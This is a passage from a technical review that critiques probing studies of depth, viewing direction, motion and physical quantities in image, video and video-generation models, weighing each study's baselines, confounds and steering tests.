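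The rise in error has a simpler explanation. Once its weights w are projected out, the probe can only output its constant b, so its new error is the error of always predicting b. The error would rise this way for any probe that had predicted better than its own constant. A random direction in 768 dimensions barely overlaps with w, so the random directions don't make the result non-trivial. Sanghavi argues that they do, but acknowledges that the procedure removes the information the probe uses. Finding out whether depth lies in one direction would require fitting a new probe.

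At layer 6 the error after removal was 0.1305, so a constant guess can do at least that well. The error was 0.107 with random weights and 0.0875 after training. Random weights therefore give at most about 55 per cent of the trained network's advantage over a constant guess.

In a second experiment, Sanghavi swapped only the component along w between 20 pairs of pictures and measured the effect with the probes of later layers. A swap at layer 8 kept 76 per cent of its effect at layer 9 and 18 per cent at layer 12. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But each layer has its own probe, and two probes can predict equally well with quite different weights, so the measured effect would also shrink if the network left the swapped component unchanged and the later probe gave it less weight. Sanghavi notes that neither experiment tests whether the network uses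 depth to classify images.

### Surfaces behind the first one

A depth map records, for each pixel, the distance to the first surface along the line of sight. A layered depth image also records the distances to the surfaces behind it. For a pixel showing the front of a chair, these could be the back of the chair and then the wall. The hidden distances are even less certain than the visible ones, so a network can only estimate them from what similar scenes usually contain.

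Akola and Fouhey (2026), in *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations*, probed for these distances in VGGT and WorldMirror, two models that predict camera positions and depth from one or more pictures of a scene. They widened the last layer of the part that outputs depth so that it gave four surfaces instead of one, and trained only that layer. The average error, as a fraction of the true distance, was 0.197 for the probe on VGGT and 0.167 for the probe on WorldMirror, compared with 0.319 for always predicting the average layered image of the data set. Akola and Fouhey write that the probes halve the error, which is about right for WorldMirror (48 per cent lower) but not for VGGT (38 per cent).

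These scores combine visible and hidden surfaces, and the models learned to predict visible depth. Suppose a readout has an error of 0.05 on visible surfaces and 0.319 on hidden ones, no better than the average image. If half of the scored points are visible, its overall error is about 0.18, which is lower than VGGT's. Separate scores for visible and hidden surfaces would show whether the readouts do better than the average image on hidden ones. A baseline that predicts hidden distances from visible depth alone would also help, since adding the typical thickness of a chair to the distance of its front already gives a fair guess for the distance of its back.

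### Viewing direction

Ding (2026), in *Beyond the Training Cameras*, studied the direction from which a camera views two objects. In ordinary pictures, objects move across the frame as the camera moves, so a probe could read the direction from their positions. To remove this shortcut, Ding used 48 rendered scenes, each with a red and a blue sphere of equal size on a checkered floor, and adjusted the focal length and the camera's orientation at every camera position to keep the centres of the spheres on the same two pixels. Only the apparent size of the spheres, their shading and shadows, and the look of the floor still change.

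The label is an angle α, which is 0° when the camera looks at right angles to the line joining the spheres. Angles of 1° and 359° are nearly the same direction but far apart as numbers, so Ding describes each angle by the pair (cos α, sin α), which is (1, 0) at 0° and (0, 1) at 90°. The activations are averages over a small square at the centre of each sphere, r for the red one and s for the blue one. The main hypothesis concerns their difference:

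r − s ≈ m + w₁ cos α + w₂ sin α

Here m is the average difference along one camera path in one scene, while w₁ and w₂ are directions that all scenes share. As the camera circles the pair, the difference should trace an ellipse in the plane they span. Ding fitted w₁ and w₂ by predicting activations from the angle, the reverse of ordinary probing, so they resemble activation patterns more than probe weights.

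In PixArt-α, a diffusion model that generates pictures from text, the plane accounted for 71 per cent of the variation along camera paths in eight scenes not used to fit it. For either sphere's activations alone, the figure was 5 per cent, so the plane describes a relation between the two. The share rose rather suddenly, from 42 per cent at block 5 to 71 per cent at block 6 (a block is one layer of the transformer). Ding obtained these figures using the same input noise for all views of a scene. With new noise for each view, the share fell to 34 per cent.

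A plane shared across scenes is a stronger finding than a plane within one scene, because almost any quantity that changes smoothly as the camera circles the scene has a component that follows cos α and sin α. But image cues that change with α in the same way in every scene would also produce a shared plane.

### Camera positions the probe has not seen

Ding also fitted ordinary linear probes that predict (cos α, sin α) from a single picture. The training cameras moved along six circles, and the test cameras moved along four ellipses in new scenes. Some parts of the ellipses run close to the circles. On other parts, the nearest training camera is at least half as far away as the spheres are from each other. For comparison, a small nonlinear network received only measurements of the picture, such as the areas of the spheres and the shapes of their shadows. The table gives the average error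 in degrees; random guessing gives 90.

| Model | Share of variation on the plane | Error near training cameras | Error far from them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixArt-α | 0.71 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.87 | 6.5 | 22.3 |
| DiT-XL/2 | 0.68 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| MAE | 0.53 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| CLIP | 0.54 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| SigLIP | 0.41 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
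| Picture measurements only | – | 2.4 | 63.4 |

Near the training cameras, the measurements did as well as the probes on any of the eight models, so accuracy there is weak evidence of what a model encodes. Far from the cameras, the measurements failed, while the probes on seven models stayed within about 8 degrees. Probes on the models' inputs, before the first block, were off by 73 to 98 degrees. These comparisons don't include random-weight copies of the models, so they don't show how much of the probes' success is due to training. The plane doesn't explain that success, since Stable Diffusion 3 has the strongest plane and the worst error.

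The distant camera positions were new to the probe, but the models may have seen many similar views in their own training. Every distant view also has a camera elevation that none of the probe's training views with a similar α has, so the test can't separate the effect of a new position from the effect of a new elevation.

With cylinders in place of spheres, the error far from the training cameras rose to 68 degrees for PixArt-α and 55 for DINOv2. The visible top of a cylinder changes with both α and elevation, so a probe that relies on it should fail at new elevations. Changing the light or the colours increased the error only slightly. When shapes, colours, floor and light all varied, the error was 59 degrees for PixArt-α and 34 for DINOv2.

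Ding also tested scanned household objects under realistic light. Each pair of objects had its own plane, but no model had one that all scenes shared. Far from the training cameras, the error was within 14 degrees for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and within 22 for MAE, but PixArt-α and Stable Diffusion 3 did worse than random guessing. The earlier result therefore holds for plain spheres and some variations on them, but only partly for realistic objects.

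### Editing the viewing direction

To test whether PixArt-α uses the plane, Ding replaced the spheres' coordinates on it at block 6 with their averages, then read α from later blocks. This raised the error at block 7 from 7 to 37 degrees. Removing six other directions that carried at least as much variation raised it only to 9. By the last block, the error after removing the plane had fallen to 13 degrees, so later blocks recovered much of the information about α from elsewhere.

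Editing the coordinates to set a new viewing direction did not work. Rotating them by 180 degrees left the reading at block 7 about 90 degrees from both the old angle and the new one, and later blocks drifted back towards the old one. Ding then held the coordinates at a new angle while PixArt-α regenerated pictures of the scenes. In the eight pictures that the model could reproduce faithfully without an edit, edits meant to turn the view by 90 or 180 degrees turned it by at most 7. The edits also changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the floor's texture.

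A second method adjusted the picture itself during generation to bring the probe's output to the requested angle. The output could reach that angle, but the spheres changed colour and the viewpoint stayed the same. The edits to depth maps in Stable Diffusion did change the layout of the picture, and they covered every location. Ding edited or read only the spheres, which occupy 5 per cent of the compressed picture, while the evidence for the viewpoint is spread across the floor, the shadows and the background.

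### Depth from outlines

The last case is a network trained to measure depth. In fringe projection, a projector casts stripes on an object and a camera records how the surface displaces them. A point's position within a stripe gives its depth precisely, but only if one knows which stripe it is in. The standard method identifies the stripe by projecting a series of patterns. Haroon, Lakshman and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry*, trained networks to measure depth from a single image of simulated objects about 2 metres away. The best network had an average error of 14.5 millimetres on objects about 80 millimetres deep. The researchers suspected that it recognises outlines and fills in a typical shape.

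Haroon and colleagues get some of their evidence from probes at nine layers. The average squared error was 0.00038 for a map of edges and 0.00107 for depth, and they conclude from this that edges are 2.82 times more decodable. They call the probes linear, although each has four convolutional layers.

The depth and edge losses can't be compared directly, because a squared error has to be judged against the variance of its target. An edge map is zero almost everywhere, so its variance may be small. If it were 0.001, the edge probes would have an R² of 0.62. If the variance of the depth maps were 0.05, the depth probes would have an R² of 0.98, and depth would be much easier to decode than edges. Haroon and colleagues don't report the variances. They also computed the edges from the true depth maps, so any layer that encodes depth accurately also encodes the edges. Losses for the same target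 can be compared across layers. The depth loss falls from 0.0023 in the first layer to 0.0004 near the output, while the edge loss hardly changes.

In their other, more informative test, Haroon and colleagues gave the network a picture of a flat plane 1.8 metres away, with valid stripes but no shape to recognise. A correct output would have the same value everywhere. The network's output ranged from −1.19 to 4.38, although the training values all lay between 0 and 1, and averaged 0.088. Haroon and colleagues interpret the low average as a sign that the network mistook the plane for background. That interpretation is less certain than the failure itself, because each object's depth in the training data was rescaled so that its nearest point was 0, the same value as the background.

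The network evidently could not infer a flat surface from regular stripes. But a plane is unlike any of the 40 training objects, so even a network that relied on the stripes might fail on it. A picture that combines the outline of a familiar object with the stripes of a different surface would test whether the network relies on the outline or the stripes.

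## Motion speed and direction in video encoders

An object's image speed, in pixels per frame or degrees of visual angle per second, depends on both its physical speed and its distance. For an object that moves at right angles to the line of sight,

image speed = f × V / Z

where V is the physical speed, Z the distance from the camera and f the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a ball 10 metres away that rolls at 2 metres per second crosses 200 pixels per second. A network therefore needs an estimate of distance to get from image speed to physical speed. A ball that comes straight at the camera doesn't cross the picture at all, and only the growth of its image shows that it is moving.

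If an image moves 3 pixels to the right and 4 pixels up per frame, its speed is √(3² + 4²) = 5 pixels per frame and its direction is about 53° above the horizontal. Reversing the motion turns the direction by 180° and leaves the speed unchanged. Many simple measurements of a video, such as how much the pixels change from frame to frame, also stay the same when the motion reverses, so they can serve as proxies for speed but not for direction.

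### Speed and flicker

Vision scientists often test motion detectors with gratings, patterns of light and dark stripes that drift at a steady rate. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle. Its temporal frequency is the number of cycles that pass a fixed point each second, in hertz (Hz). Its speed is

speed = temporal frequency / spatial frequency

A grating of 2 cycles per degree that drifts at 8 Hz moves at 4 degrees per second, while one of 4 cycles per degree that also drifts at 8 Hz moves at 2 degrees per second. At any fixed point, both gratings get lighter and darker eight times a second, so a detector that responds only to the rate of flicker gives the same output for both.

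A probe that seems to decode speed may actually decode flicker rate, and the error is easy to miss if every grating has the same stripe width. At 2 cycles per degree, speeds of 1, 2 and 4 degrees per second produce flicker at 2, 4 and 8 Hz, so a probe on a flicker detector predicts speed perfectly. A grating with 4 cycles per degree moving at 2 degrees per second also flickers at 8 Hz, and the same probe would output 4 degrees per second, twice the true speed. To find the error, researchers have to vary stripe width independently of speed. Frame rate also limits direction detection. At 24 frames per second, a 16 Hz grating moves two thirds of a cycle between frames, which produces exactly the same frames as a third of a cycle in the opposite direction, so no detector can reliably tell direction above 12 Hz.

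### Motion energy

Edward Adelson and James Bergen described the standard model of a biological motion detector in 1985. If one plots a single row of pixels against time, a moving edge becomes a slanted line, and the slant depends on the edge's speed and direction. A filter whose weights slant the same way gives a large weighted sum when such an edge passes. With a drifting grating, though, the sum swings between positive and negative as light and dark stripes go by. The model therefore uses two filters a quarter of a cycle apart, squares both outputs and adds them. For a grating of contrast C, this gives

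E = (gC cos φ)² + (gC sin φ)² = g²C²

where φ is the position of the stripes at that moment and g measures how well the filters match the grating's spatial and temporal frequency. The result, called motion energy, no longer depends on φ. Subtracting the energy of a leftward detector from that of a rightward one gives a signed signal for direction.

Motion energy still depends on contrast. Suppose a detector has g = 1 for a grating that moves at 4 degrees per second and g = 0.5 for the same stripes at 2 degrees per second. At a contrast of 0.2, the faster grating produces an energy of 0.04. At a contrast of 0.4, the slower one produces 0.25 × 0.16, which is also 0.04. One detector alone therefore can't distinguish a fast grating at low contrast from a slow one at higher contrast. Dividing the detector's energy by that of a second detector, tuned to a different speed, cancels the contrast.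 Because g depends on stripe width as well as speed, estimating speed well requires comparing several detectors.

V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 could compute something similar in their first few layers. The first linear map can take the difference between two frames, the nonlinear function in the MLP can compute the magnitude of that difference, and a probe on averaged tokens adds up the results over the whole picture. The total grows with speed, but also with the contrast and size of the moving object.

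### A rolling ball

Joseph and colleagues probed every layer of three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and of VideoMAE-v2. Their main clips show one ball rolling in a straight line across a floor, filmed by a fixed camera 10 metres overhead. The 392 clips combine eight directions, seven speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second and seven starting positions. Each has 16 frames at 24 frames per second. In another 280 clips, the ball starts at rest and accelerates at 2 to 10 metres per second squared. The ball, floor and lighting stay the same throughout.

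Linear probes on averaged tokens predicted speed and the magnitude of acceleration from the early layers onwards. Direction became readable only about a third of the way through the network. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible from impossible events in IntPhys, a set of simulated clips in which, for example, an object may vanish. Their accuracy rose from chance, about 50 per cent, to between 85 and 95 per cent. It was highest in the middle layers and declined towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the layers where accuracy rises the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar rise, but the smaller ones did not reliably show it.

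Probes that detect shuffled frames also improved suddenly at this point, but probes that count objects, classify photographs or name everyday actions did not, so the rise isn't a general effect of depth.

In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, tokens already hold direction signals before the rise, but these signals are tied to particular places in the picture. Between layers 7 and 8, probes on single patches suddenly became reliable, and probes fitted on one half of the frame began to work on the other half. So a third of the way through the network, a direction signal emerges that is the same wherever the ball is. Probes for individual objects in CLEVRER, a set of simulated scenes with several objects, improved at the same depth, but their R² was at most about 0.35, compared with 0.97 for the single ball.

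### Speed or the amount of change

The camera and floor are fixed, so the probes' labels, in pixels per frame, are almost proportional to physical speed. The results therefore can't show that the networks estimate physical speed rather than speed in the image.

The early layers may measure the total change between frames rather than image speed. At 24 frames per second, the ball moves about 4 centimetres per frame at the lowest speed and 29 at the highest, less than half its diameter of 60 centimetres. Over this range, the area that the ball newly covers in each frame is nearly proportional to its speed, and is about 6.7 times as large at 7 metres per second as at 1. The total change therefore follows speed closely in every direction, and a network can compute it without tracking the ball. This would also explain why speed is readable in much earlier layers than direction. Joseph and colleagues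 report no speed probes on frame differences or on random-weight copies of the networks, either of which would test this explanation. Clips with balls of different sizes and contrasts would also test it, because an estimate of speed should stay the same when only the ball's contrast changes.

The acceleration result has a similar problem. Joseph and colleagues argue that, since velocity and acceleration are readable at the same depth, the networks don't derive acceleration from velocity. But every accelerating ball starts at rest and rolls for the same time, so its average speed is exactly proportional to its acceleration. A probe for acceleration would score perfectly if it read only average speed. To separate acceleration from average speed, one could compare a ball that speeds up from 2 to 4 metres per second with one that rolls steadily at 3.

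In real traffic footage, too, plain change is readable before signed motion. In *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, Zhou (2026) fine-tuned a 12-layer VideoMAE-v2 to predict collisions from dashboard-camera video, then fitted linear probes for quantities computed from the pixels. Flow is the estimated displacement of each pixel between frames, and looming is the expansion at the centre of the picture beyond what the camera's own forward motion explains. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive clip above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

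| Quantity | Best layer (0 to 11) | Best score | Score at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame-to-frame change (R²) | 0 | 0.978 | 0.824 |
| Size of flow (R²) | 4 | 0.960 | 0.852 |
| Expansion from camera motion (R²) | 4 | 0.708 | 0.575 |
| Looming (R²) | 4 | 0.623 | 0.489 |
| Approach or retreat (AUC) | 4 | 0.881 | 0.837 |
| Collision ahead (AUC) | 11 | 0.815 | 0.815 |

Frame-to-frame change is a sum of squared differences, so no linear probe on raw pixels could compute it, but a probe can evidently read it after one layer. Probe performance for quantities that depend on how things move peaks about a third of the way up the network, close to where direction emerges in V-JEPA 2. All of these quantities are properties of the image; for example, the image of a nearby wall expands faster than that of a distant one at the same driving speed.

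Zhou also halved the network's computation in six different ways and checked how well each preserved the probes' scores. How well a method preserved the scores hardly correlated with its accuracy on the hardest collision-free clips (r = 0.22). Six methods are too few to rule out a relation, but the result is no evidence that the network depends on what the probes read.

*V-JEPA-LM* (Kim, Kim and Choi, 2026) controlled for scene content by changing the playback speed of ordinary videos. Each test item contains two copies of one clip, and the task is to tell whether one copy plays faster than, slower than or at the same speed as the other. A linear probe on V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of the encoder, answered 86.7 per cent of the items correctly. A probe on SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately, answered 36.4 per cent correctly, close to the chance level of 33.3 per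 cent. But the faster copy also changes more from frame to frame, so this test doesn't separate speed from the amount of change either.

### The ring of directions and the steering test

Direction is an angle, so a probe predicts its sine and cosine, as in the study of viewing direction. Joseph and colleagues also described single units this way, fitting to each MLP unit the curve

activation = β₀ + β₁ cos θ + β₂ sin θ

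where θ is the direction of motion. The angle at which the curve peaks is the unit's preferred direction. In layer 8 of V-JEPA 2, most units were strongly tuned to direction, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. When plotted by β₁ and β₂, the units formed a ring, whereas in layer 0 the tuning was sporadic. Joseph and colleagues compare the ring with direction-selective cells in the visual cortex of primates. They found no such ring for speed, which is unsurprising because speeds don't wrap around.

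A probe could predict the ball's direction partly from its position. The balls start within 2 metres of the centre along each axis, and the fastest travel about 4.4 metres during a clip, so a ball far to the right in the last frame has probably moved right. If starting positions are uniform and all the balls stay in view, the final horizontal position alone predicts the cosine of the direction with an R² of about 0.6. The actual score is 0.97, so position can't be the whole explanation. But some of the sudden rise may come from position becoming readable, because V-JEPA 2 introduces position through attention instead of adding position vectors to its tokens.

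Joseph and colleagues used a version of iterative nullspace projection to count the directions in activation space that encode the ball's direction of motion. They found roughly 40 to 50 at a third of the depth, though the count depends on the stopping rule. They then edited the activations at layer 8 so that the probes would give a chosen angle. The average error was below 0.5° when they used all the probes and above 80° when they used only one.

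The error below 0.5° is weaker evidence than it looks, because the edit solves for activations that make these same probes give the chosen angle. In a better test, described in an appendix, Joseph and colleagues fitted the steering probes on 240 clips, edited the activations of 103 others towards 90° and measured the resulting angle with a separate probe fitted on those 103. The measured angle was on average 82.9° from the target without editing and 11.9° with 20 steering probes. With five or fewer steering probes, the average error stayed above 50°.

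The failure of small edits doesn't necessarily mean that direction is spread over dozens of dimensions. If two good probes have nearly perpendicular weights, moving activations along one probe's weights barely changes the other's output. An edit along the activation pattern might need fewer dimensions. However, Joseph and colleagues tried changing only the ring, in the MLP units, and report that this didn't steer direction effectively.

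Both steering tests use probes on the edited activations to score the result. Neither measures whether later layers, or the network's predictions about hidden parts of the video, change to match the new direction. The tests show that editing can change what a linear probe decodes at layer 8, but they are not evidence that V-JEPA 2 uses that information.

### One mechanism or two

Direction and the ability to tell possible from impossible events emerge at the same depth, so one may support the other. Joseph and colleagues argue that the network doesn't reuse direction to judge events, because the two sets of probe weights are nearly perpendicular. At layer 8, the direction subspace contains 12.9 per cent of the subspace for event judgements, about what a random subspace of the same size would contain (13.3 per cent). But this is weak evidence that the two tasks share no information, because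 probes with different weights can read the same quantity.

They propose instead that both tasks depend on attention between tokens close together in space and time. To test this, they blocked such attention in the Physics Emergence Zone. The spatial conditions block attention to patches within a given distance, and the temporal conditions block attention to a given number of neighbouring time steps, out of the clip's eight.

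| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Possible or impossible (%) | Photograph classification (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2 | 33.3 |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Within 3 patches and within 1 time step | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

Without attention to the nearest three time steps, direction keeps 86 per cent of its original R², while event judgements fall almost to chance. With the combined removal in the last row, direction keeps only 14 per cent, but event judgements keep 41 per cent of their advantage over guessing. The combined removal therefore hurts direction more and event judgements less, which suggests that the two tasks don't rely on a single process that each condition damages to some degree. If they did, the condition that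 hurt direction more should also hurt event judgements more, even if one task were more fragile.

The results fit better with two processes in the same layers. The network seems able to get direction from either nearby patches or adjacent time steps, since blocking one alone does little harm but blocking both does severe harm. Event judgements depend more on attention across time. The two processes may still share some attention heads, the parallel units into which a transformer divides attention.

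Calling the larger temporal removals "local" is also questionable. Blocking attention within three time steps cuts a token off from its own frame too, and leaves a token in the fourth step able to attend only to the eighth. The damage may come from losing most of the clip. Joseph and colleagues suppressed attention only in this zone, so it is unclear whether the same suppression in other layers would be less harmful. They also don't state whether they refitted the probes afterwards. If they didn't, some of the lost accuracy may reflect information that moved to other directions.

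*What, Where, and How* (2026) probes V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 layer by layer and finds strong information about camera motion in the middle to late layers, which agrees with the late emergence of direction. It finds no robust representation of intuitive physics, which suggests that high scores on IntPhys may not carry over to other tests.

### What a single frame can't contain

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, turned the observation that a still frame without motion blur doesn't show speed into a short proof about world models, networks that predict what will happen next from the present state and an action. Let q be the positions of everything in the scene. A renderer without blur produces a frame o = g(q), and an encoder turns the frame into a vector

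z = E(o) = E(g(q))

The vector z depends only on the positions q. If the same positions can occur with different velocities, no probe can recover the velocity from z, regardless of the encoder's size or training time. A probe can still recover velocity in a data set where position predicts it, for example because every ball speeds up as it rolls down the same slope.

Zhang and colleagues tested LeWM, a world model that learns to predict the vector of the next single frame. On its four official benchmarks, linear probes read positions with an R² of about 0.94 to 0.98, while every velocity probe scored slightly below zero. An earlier version of their test had found an R² of about 0.86 for velocity because it split the data randomly by frame. Splitting by episode removed the effect.

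In another test, objects started in identical positions with opposite velocities. The starting frames were identical to the pixel, so a predictor that receives only the current frame must forecast the same future for both. In three simulated environments, the difference between its forecasts was exactly zero, while the true paths diverged.

Velocity probes also failed when they received the vectors of three consecutive frames. The proof doesn't predict this, because a linear probe can get an average velocity by subtracting one position from another. One reason may be that the position estimates are too imprecise. A position probe with an R² of 0.95 has a typical error of about 22 per cent of the spread in positions, which can easily exceed the distance an object moves between frames. The benchmarks also contribute to the failure. PushT, in which an agent pushes a block, damps motion so strongly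 that velocity hardly persists. In Reacher, a simulated arm, random forces change the velocity faster than the frames can capture.

Zhang and colleagues address this problem by computing the differences between successive frame vectors and giving the predictor a separate code for motion. In simulations of a ball, a pendulum and a cart balancing a pole, linear readings of this code correlated with true velocity at 0.57, 0.88 and 0.30, respectively. For single-frame vectors, the correlations were close to zero, except for 0.11 for the cart.

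The proof covers only encoders that receive one frame at a time, although the paper's title refers to JEPA world models. It does not apply to V-JEPA 2, whose tokens each start from two frames.

### Direction that is unused or barely readable

A linear probe can identify motion direction very accurately from the output of an encoder that processes frames separately, if the probe receives all the frames. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) made simple videos of one object moving left, right, up or down. They randomised where the object started and stopped and tested on new paths, which makes position much less useful as a shortcut. In LLaVA-Video-7B, a model that answers questions about videos, a linear probe on the vision encoder identified the direction 99.8 per cent of the time. The encoder outputs a separate set of tokens for each frame, so the probe could compare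 the frames itself.

The model answered correctly only 27.6 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Yet probes inside the language model, at the position from which it predicts its answer, recovered the direction with about 95 per cent accuracy. After training on 100,000 synthetic videos, the model answered 99.7 per cent of new questions of the same kind correctly, so it had lacked the link between the direction and the answer option. Kim and colleagues found the same gap between probe accuracy and answer accuracy for playback speed. A language model connected to V-JEPA 2.1 and trained on ordinary captions and questions scored 33.7 per cent, which is chance, on items for which the probe identified the speed with 86.7 per cent accuracy. Adding training questions whose answers depended on how the researchers had altered the video raised the model's score to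 92.8 per cent.

In models of the mouse brain, by contrast, even probes recover little information about direction. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) trained networks with eight image encoders to predict the activity of neurons in the primary visual cortex of freely moving mice. Each network processes five frames separately, then combines them in a recurrent layer, which updates a running state after every frame. The paper then fitted linear probes to the frozen networks on three tasks with artificial stimuli.

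| Task | Chance | Range across the eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation of a grating (8 classes) | 0.125 | 0.405 to 0.776 |
| Presence of a faint striped patch | 0.5 | 0.704 to 0.908 |
| Direction of moving dots (2 classes) | 0.5 | 0.505 to 0.562 |

Direction is hard to detect from the dots because only some of them move together. Motion to the left also changes the pixels as much as motion to the right, so the amount of change between frames doesn't indicate direction. The scores are averages over trials in which between 0 and 95 per cent of the dots moved together, and the trials at 0 per cent pull the average towards chance because they have no direction to find. But most of the networks stayed near chance at every percentage, and only a few improved clearly as more dots moved together.

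Networks that predicted the neurons better tended to do better on the dots (r = 0.69), but with eight networks this could be chance (p = 0.06). The result shows that a network can learn from video, predict neurons moderately well and still have almost no linearly readable signal for which way a field of dots is moving. This doesn't mean that the mouse's cortex lacks information about direction, because the result concerns the networks, whose predictions correlated with the recorded activity at only 0.39 to 0.53.

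## Speed, momentum and gravity in video generators

A video encoder such as V-JEPA 2 receives a finished clip, whereas a generator produces one. Wan 2.1 generates clips of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels. Its compression network compresses the first frame by itself and each later group of four frames together. This gives 21 compressed frames, each with 60 by 104 positions and 16 numbers per position. The transformer joins these positions in blocks of two by two, so it processes 1,560 tokens per compressed frame, or 32,760 in total.

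### Noise, and the clip underneath it

In a common form of training, the transformer receives a mixture of a compressed clip z and random noise ε:

x = (1 − σ) z + σ ε

The share of noise, σ, runs from 0 to 1. The transformer receives the noisy clip x = (1 − σ)z + σε and learns to predict the velocity v = z − ε, which points from the noise towards the clip. Each generation step moves x a little way along the predicted velocity. At any stage, x + σv is the model's estimate of the finished clip, because (1 − σ)z + σε + σ(z − ε) = z. If one number in the clip is 2, its noise is −1 and σ is 0.5, the transformer receives 0.5 and the correct velocity is 3. If it predicts 2.6 instead, its estimate of the number is 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.6 = 1.8.

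Probing for speed requires activations from a clip in which the speed is known. Kneifl and colleagues get them by adding noise to a simulated clip and running the transformer on it once. The input therefore still contains the moving ball, if only faintly, and a high probe score may reflect only that faint signal. Each compressed frame merges several video frames, so it can show motion before the transformer processes it. The three generators in the study also receive a clean first frame, which shows the ball's size and starting point.

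The study's baseline is a probe on this input, the noised clip together with the compressed first frame. It uses the same kind of ridge regression as the probe on the activations and averages over the same positions.

### Three simulated scenes

Kneifl and colleagues rendered 200 videos for each of three scenarios: a ball rolling across a floor, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball flying through the air under a gravity between 0.14 and 0.26 metres per second squared. This gravity is less than 3 per cent of the Earth's and keeps the ball in the air for the whole 3.4-second video. When they cross-validated the probes, they kept all frames of a video in the same fold. With labels shuffled between videos, the average R² was −0.056.

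The table gives R² at σ = 0.5, averaged over ten layers, with the input baseline's score in brackets. Both scores use only the positions on the balls.

| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling: speed | 0.98 (0.84) | 0.98 (0.85) | 0.91 (0.78) |
| Rolling: direction, x component | 0.99 (0.92) | 0.99 (0.74) | 0.87 (0.88) |
| Rolling: momentum | 0.93 (0.48) | 0.90 (0.50) | 0.85 (0.52) |
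| Collision: total momentum | 0.74 (0.50) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.58 (0.59) |
| Collision: angle of approach | 0.54 (−0.05) | 0.33 (0.02) | 0.03 (0.05) |
| Flight: gravity | 0.92 (0.27) | 0.90 (0.21) | 0.61 (0.30) |
| Flight: launch angle | 0.95 (0.26) | 0.92 (0.34) | 0.83 (0.18) |

Most of the rolling speed signal can already be read from the input, so it looks like the best result in the table only if the baseline is ignored. Gravity is more interesting because, even with the cleanest input tested, the activations outperform the baseline on gravity and launch angle by 0.40 to 0.69 in every model.

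At the other extreme, with σ = 0.99, the baseline was at chance for every quantity, but the activations already gave the rolling ball's speed and direction precisely. The transformer can't create information about the ball's path, so it must extract it from an input that is 99 per cent noise, although Kneifl and colleagues conclude that it constructs the physical information. Extraction is possible because the input is so large. Averaging about 10,000 numbers that share the same signal brings the noise down to the signal's level, and a compressed clip in Wan has about 2.1 million numbers. The transformer can also use the ball's appearance in the first frame to locate it in the rest of the clip, which a weighted sum of averaged inputs can't do.

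Momentum and kinetic energy are hard to tell apart in these scenes. The magnitude of momentum correlates with kinetic energy at 0.85, so a readout of that magnitude alone would predict energy with an R² of about 0.72. The probes on the balls scored only slightly higher for total energy in collisions, at 0.73 to 0.79. Mass is another confound because it depends only on the radius and correlates with both quantities at more than 0.7. To separate momentum from energy, one could compare a ball of 1 kilogram at 2 metres per second with one of 2 kilograms at 1 metre per second. They have the same momentum, but the lighter ball has twice the kinetic energy.

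### The tokens on the ball

The tokens on and just around the ball make up 1 to 2 per cent of the total, about 16 to 31 per compressed frame in Wan. Averaging only these tokens gave much better results than averaging every token in the video. For gravity, R² rose from 0.13 to 0.92 in Wan, from 0.23 to 0.90 in CogVideoX and from 0.17 to 0.61 in Open-Sora. Using only the token at the ball's centre gave slightly worse results than averaging all the tokens on and around the ball.

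Part of this gain comes from removing irrelevant tokens from the average, and it doesn't extend to every quantity. For total momentum in collisions, the average over all tokens did better in all three models (for example, 0.82 against 0.74 in Wan). A ball's radius was about as readable from all tokens as from the ball's own tokens.

To test whether other tokens hold the same information, Kneifl and colleagues read tokens from disks of equal size away from the ball. A disk fixed at the mirror image of the ball's starting point gave much lower scores. One that followed the mirror image of the ball's path held some information about direction, but much less than the tokens on the ball.

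The moving mirror disk is an important control because the researchers use the ball's true position from the simulator to place the disk on the ball. If activations reflect where a token lies in the picture, the probe can infer the ball's path from the choice of tokens. With the ranges used for the flying balls, height at the end of the clip alone accounts for about half of the variance in gravity, since stronger gravity makes a ball fall farther. The mirror disk provides the same information about the path but scores lower, so position can't explain the whole result.

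The same concern applies to the study's most striking results, which come from a single compressed frame. A probe on the clean compressed frame predicts gravity with an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, while a probe on the activations at that frame reaches 0.41 to 0.81. A probe on one ordinary video frame is at chance. Because one position can't reveal an acceleration, Kneifl and colleagues take this as evidence that the transformer gathers information across time and stores it at the ball. Their reasoning holds for the first frame, but late in a clip position and gravity are related, and activations might reveal the disk's position where averaged pixel colours wouldn't. Testing a mirror disk at the same single frame would show how much of the 0.41 to 0.81 is due to position.

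The collisions are a cleaner test of whether tokens carry information from other times, because each ball has one speed before contact and another after it, and the two are only weakly correlated (0.22). Probes read each speed best from tokens in its own part of the clip. For the later speed, probes on tokens from before the collision still reached 80 per cent of that best score in Wan, 57 per cent in CogVideoX and 51 per cent in Open-Sora. Attention spans the whole clip and the later frames are in the input, so this isn't prediction in the ordinary sense.

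### New scenes, new scales

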